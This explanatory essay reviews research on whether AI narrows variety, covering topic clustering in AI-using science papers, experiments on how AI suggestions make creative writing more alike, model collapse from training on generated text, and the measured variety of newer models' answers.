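Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, compared research that used AI with research that didn't. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI among 41.3 million published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

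To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used an embedding model to place each paper in a space where similar papers are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and measured the distance from the group's centre to the farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 non-AI papers, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

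The 4.63% figure is a distance, not the share of topics that disappeared. It also depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample. AI papers also clustered more on a second measure, which is based on how evenly the papers spread across the space and doesn't have that weakness.

Papers that cited the same earlier work were also less likely to cite each other if that work used AI. The share of pairs that did was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular problems. Their best explanation is that AI works where data is plentiful. A topic's funding and earlier impact had almost no relation to how much AI research was done on it.

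None of this shows that AI has narrowed science as a whole, because the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. If the AI papers were all extra work on data-rich topics, and nobody abandoned other topics to write them, science could cover as wide a range of topics as before. AI papers may also look alike partly because their abstracts all mention neural networks. Hao and colleagues found that the career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Most of the AI in their data also predates chatbots, so the result is more about statistical tools than about writing with a language model.

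Other studies only partly agree. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified 227 million works in 46 fields by a different method and also found AI-based research concentrated in fewer topics. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it. However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by novelty and citations together. That is also only an association, and it doesn't contradict the clustering, because many papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and still all be about one topic, such as protein structure.

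The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They move to more novel questions only when AI is capable enough. Most of Hao and colleagues' data is about the weaker kind of AI.

### Better stories that resemble one another

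Experiments can test causation more directly, because researchers decide who gets to use AI. In the best-known one, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories and offered some of them plot ideas from GPT-4. As *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* summarises the result, the ideas made individual stories more creative but also more like each other.

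Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tried to find out where the loss happens. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors in one of three ways. Some had no AI. Some could use an AI's suggestions for the metaphor itself. The rest thought of their own metaphor and then got help only with the explanation. The table shows how similar the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of all the others written in the same way, so a higher number means less variety:

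| How people used AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| To suggest the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| To help explain their own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly less varied only when AI supplied the ideas. Without AI, non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers, but this difference almost disappeared when both groups used AI's ideas. When AI helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, although the explanations became more alike in style. Independent raters generally gave higher marks for creativity when AI had supplied the ideas, so a writer who wants a good mark has a reason to choose the method that reduces the group's variety most.

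Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the participants with AI. They gave three models the age, education, first language and other details of each real participant and had them write as that person. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, and the most varied simulated group had about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. Raising the models' randomness enough to close the gap produced gibberish.

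Paying people to be original can bring some variety back. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two trials in which people could use a chatbot however they liked. Half of them could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. The AI's complete drafts were strikingly similar, and many of its stories began with "I woke up", but people rarely submitted them unchanged, and their edits restored much of the variety. In the larger trial, in which 400 people wrote product pitches, the group paid for originality wrote more varied pitches. In the smaller trial, in which 200 people wrote stories, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Work by people without AI was still the most varied on most measures.

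Two reviews that pool such experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI raised individual creativity by about a quarter of a standard deviation and reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, though the second figure rests on only a handful of experiments. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies, and the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the loss of variety at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this smaller estimate means that a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The larger estimate would make it 73%. The smaller estimate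 is more believable because it draws on more studies.

The loss of variety was greatest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller on very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small narrowing in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory. A few studies suggested that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks done without AI. If that holds up, the loop could continue even if people didn't copy a model's text, because they would carry some of its patterns into their own.

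### What happens when models train on models

The last step is to train a new model on the result. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned about this in a paper titled *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, where "recursively" means that each model learns from the output of the one before. Variety can disappear this way even if every model perfectly imitates the data it learns from.

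Suppose 100 essays each contain one metaphor for time, and only one calls time a thief. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new essays, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new essays calls time a thief is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover the metaphor, because it no longer appears in the training text. If the metaphor survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it disappears within ten rounds is about 84%. A metaphor that half the essays use is almost certain to survive the next round, but after enough rounds every essay will use the same metaphor.

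Small populations can lose rare skills for much the same reason. A large collection of essays, like a large population, is better protected. If 100 essays out of 10,000 mention a thief, the chance of losing all of them in one round is practically zero. But an idea that appears only once or twice is at risk in a collection of any size. Real models can also lose ideas faster than this one, because they give common answers more often than those answers appeared in the text they learned from.

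The usual reply is that developers can keep the original 100 human essays and add new ones to them. The process then becomes a Pólya urn, where every ball stays in the urn, so no colour can vanish. The thief metaphor's share will still drift. If the model adds essays one at a time, each copying the metaphor of an essay already in the collection, that share has about a 9% chance of settling below 0.1%, down from 1%. But later models can still learn from the original essay. Developers can also limit the drift by making human text a fixed share of every training set. Keeping a variety of models may also help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues.

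An archive of older text largely resolves the worry about old knowledge, but it can't contain what people haven't written yet. If a new disease appears next year, the first accounts of it will come from people who use AI, and text from 2020 won't make those accounts more varied.

### Are newer models' answers less varied?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that newer generations of models know a wider range of things than older ones. If the loop were already strong, we might expect that range to narrow. They asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each, then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

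They measured variety with a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of claims in each group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, D is only about 2.6, because the answers are nearly as repetitive as if there were two or three claims in all.

Variety rose over the generations in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, though not in Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621, but up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. Wright and colleagues think the real gap is larger. Models gave more varied answers when they could look up web pages first. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. For topics tied to particular countries, the answers (in English) were often closer to the English Wikipedia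 than to the local-language edition, so what models leave out may matter more to some societies than to others.

A high score isn't always good, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. Also, few people would read 40 web pages or ask the same question in 200 ways. Wright and colleagues searched the web only once, in January 2026, so their study can't show whether the web itself is narrowing. It does show that later models can be more varied than earlier ones even as AI-written text spreads online.

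### What it would take to erase variety

Variety can level off even if every round of the loop removes some of it. Suppose each round removes 5% of the remaining variety. If nobody adds anything new, 60% is left after ten rounds and less than 1% after a hundred. But if people also add new ideas worth 3% of the original variety each round, the decline stops at 60%, where the loss equals the gain. None of these studies measures either rate, and the experiments mostly measure the effects of a single use of AI rather than repeated use.

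The loop between AI use and AI training would erase variety only if people took their ideas from similar models, developers let the resulting text crowd out older text, and almost nobody added anything different. In some of the experiments, people did take their ideas from similar models, but people who brought their own ideas or had a reason to stand out kept more of their variety. Developers can prevent the crowding out by keeping their archives of older text. Competition between AI companies wouldn't do much to preserve variety, because their models already give similar answers.

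A partial narrowing is much easier to imagine, especially in science. If AI works best where data is plentiful, and the research it makes possible produces more data on the same topics, those topics will become more attractive each time, and science could get stuck on them. Questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, would be neglected even more. Hao and colleagues propose building AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. A model trained only on existing text can recombine what people have written, but a new instrument may record something nobody has described.
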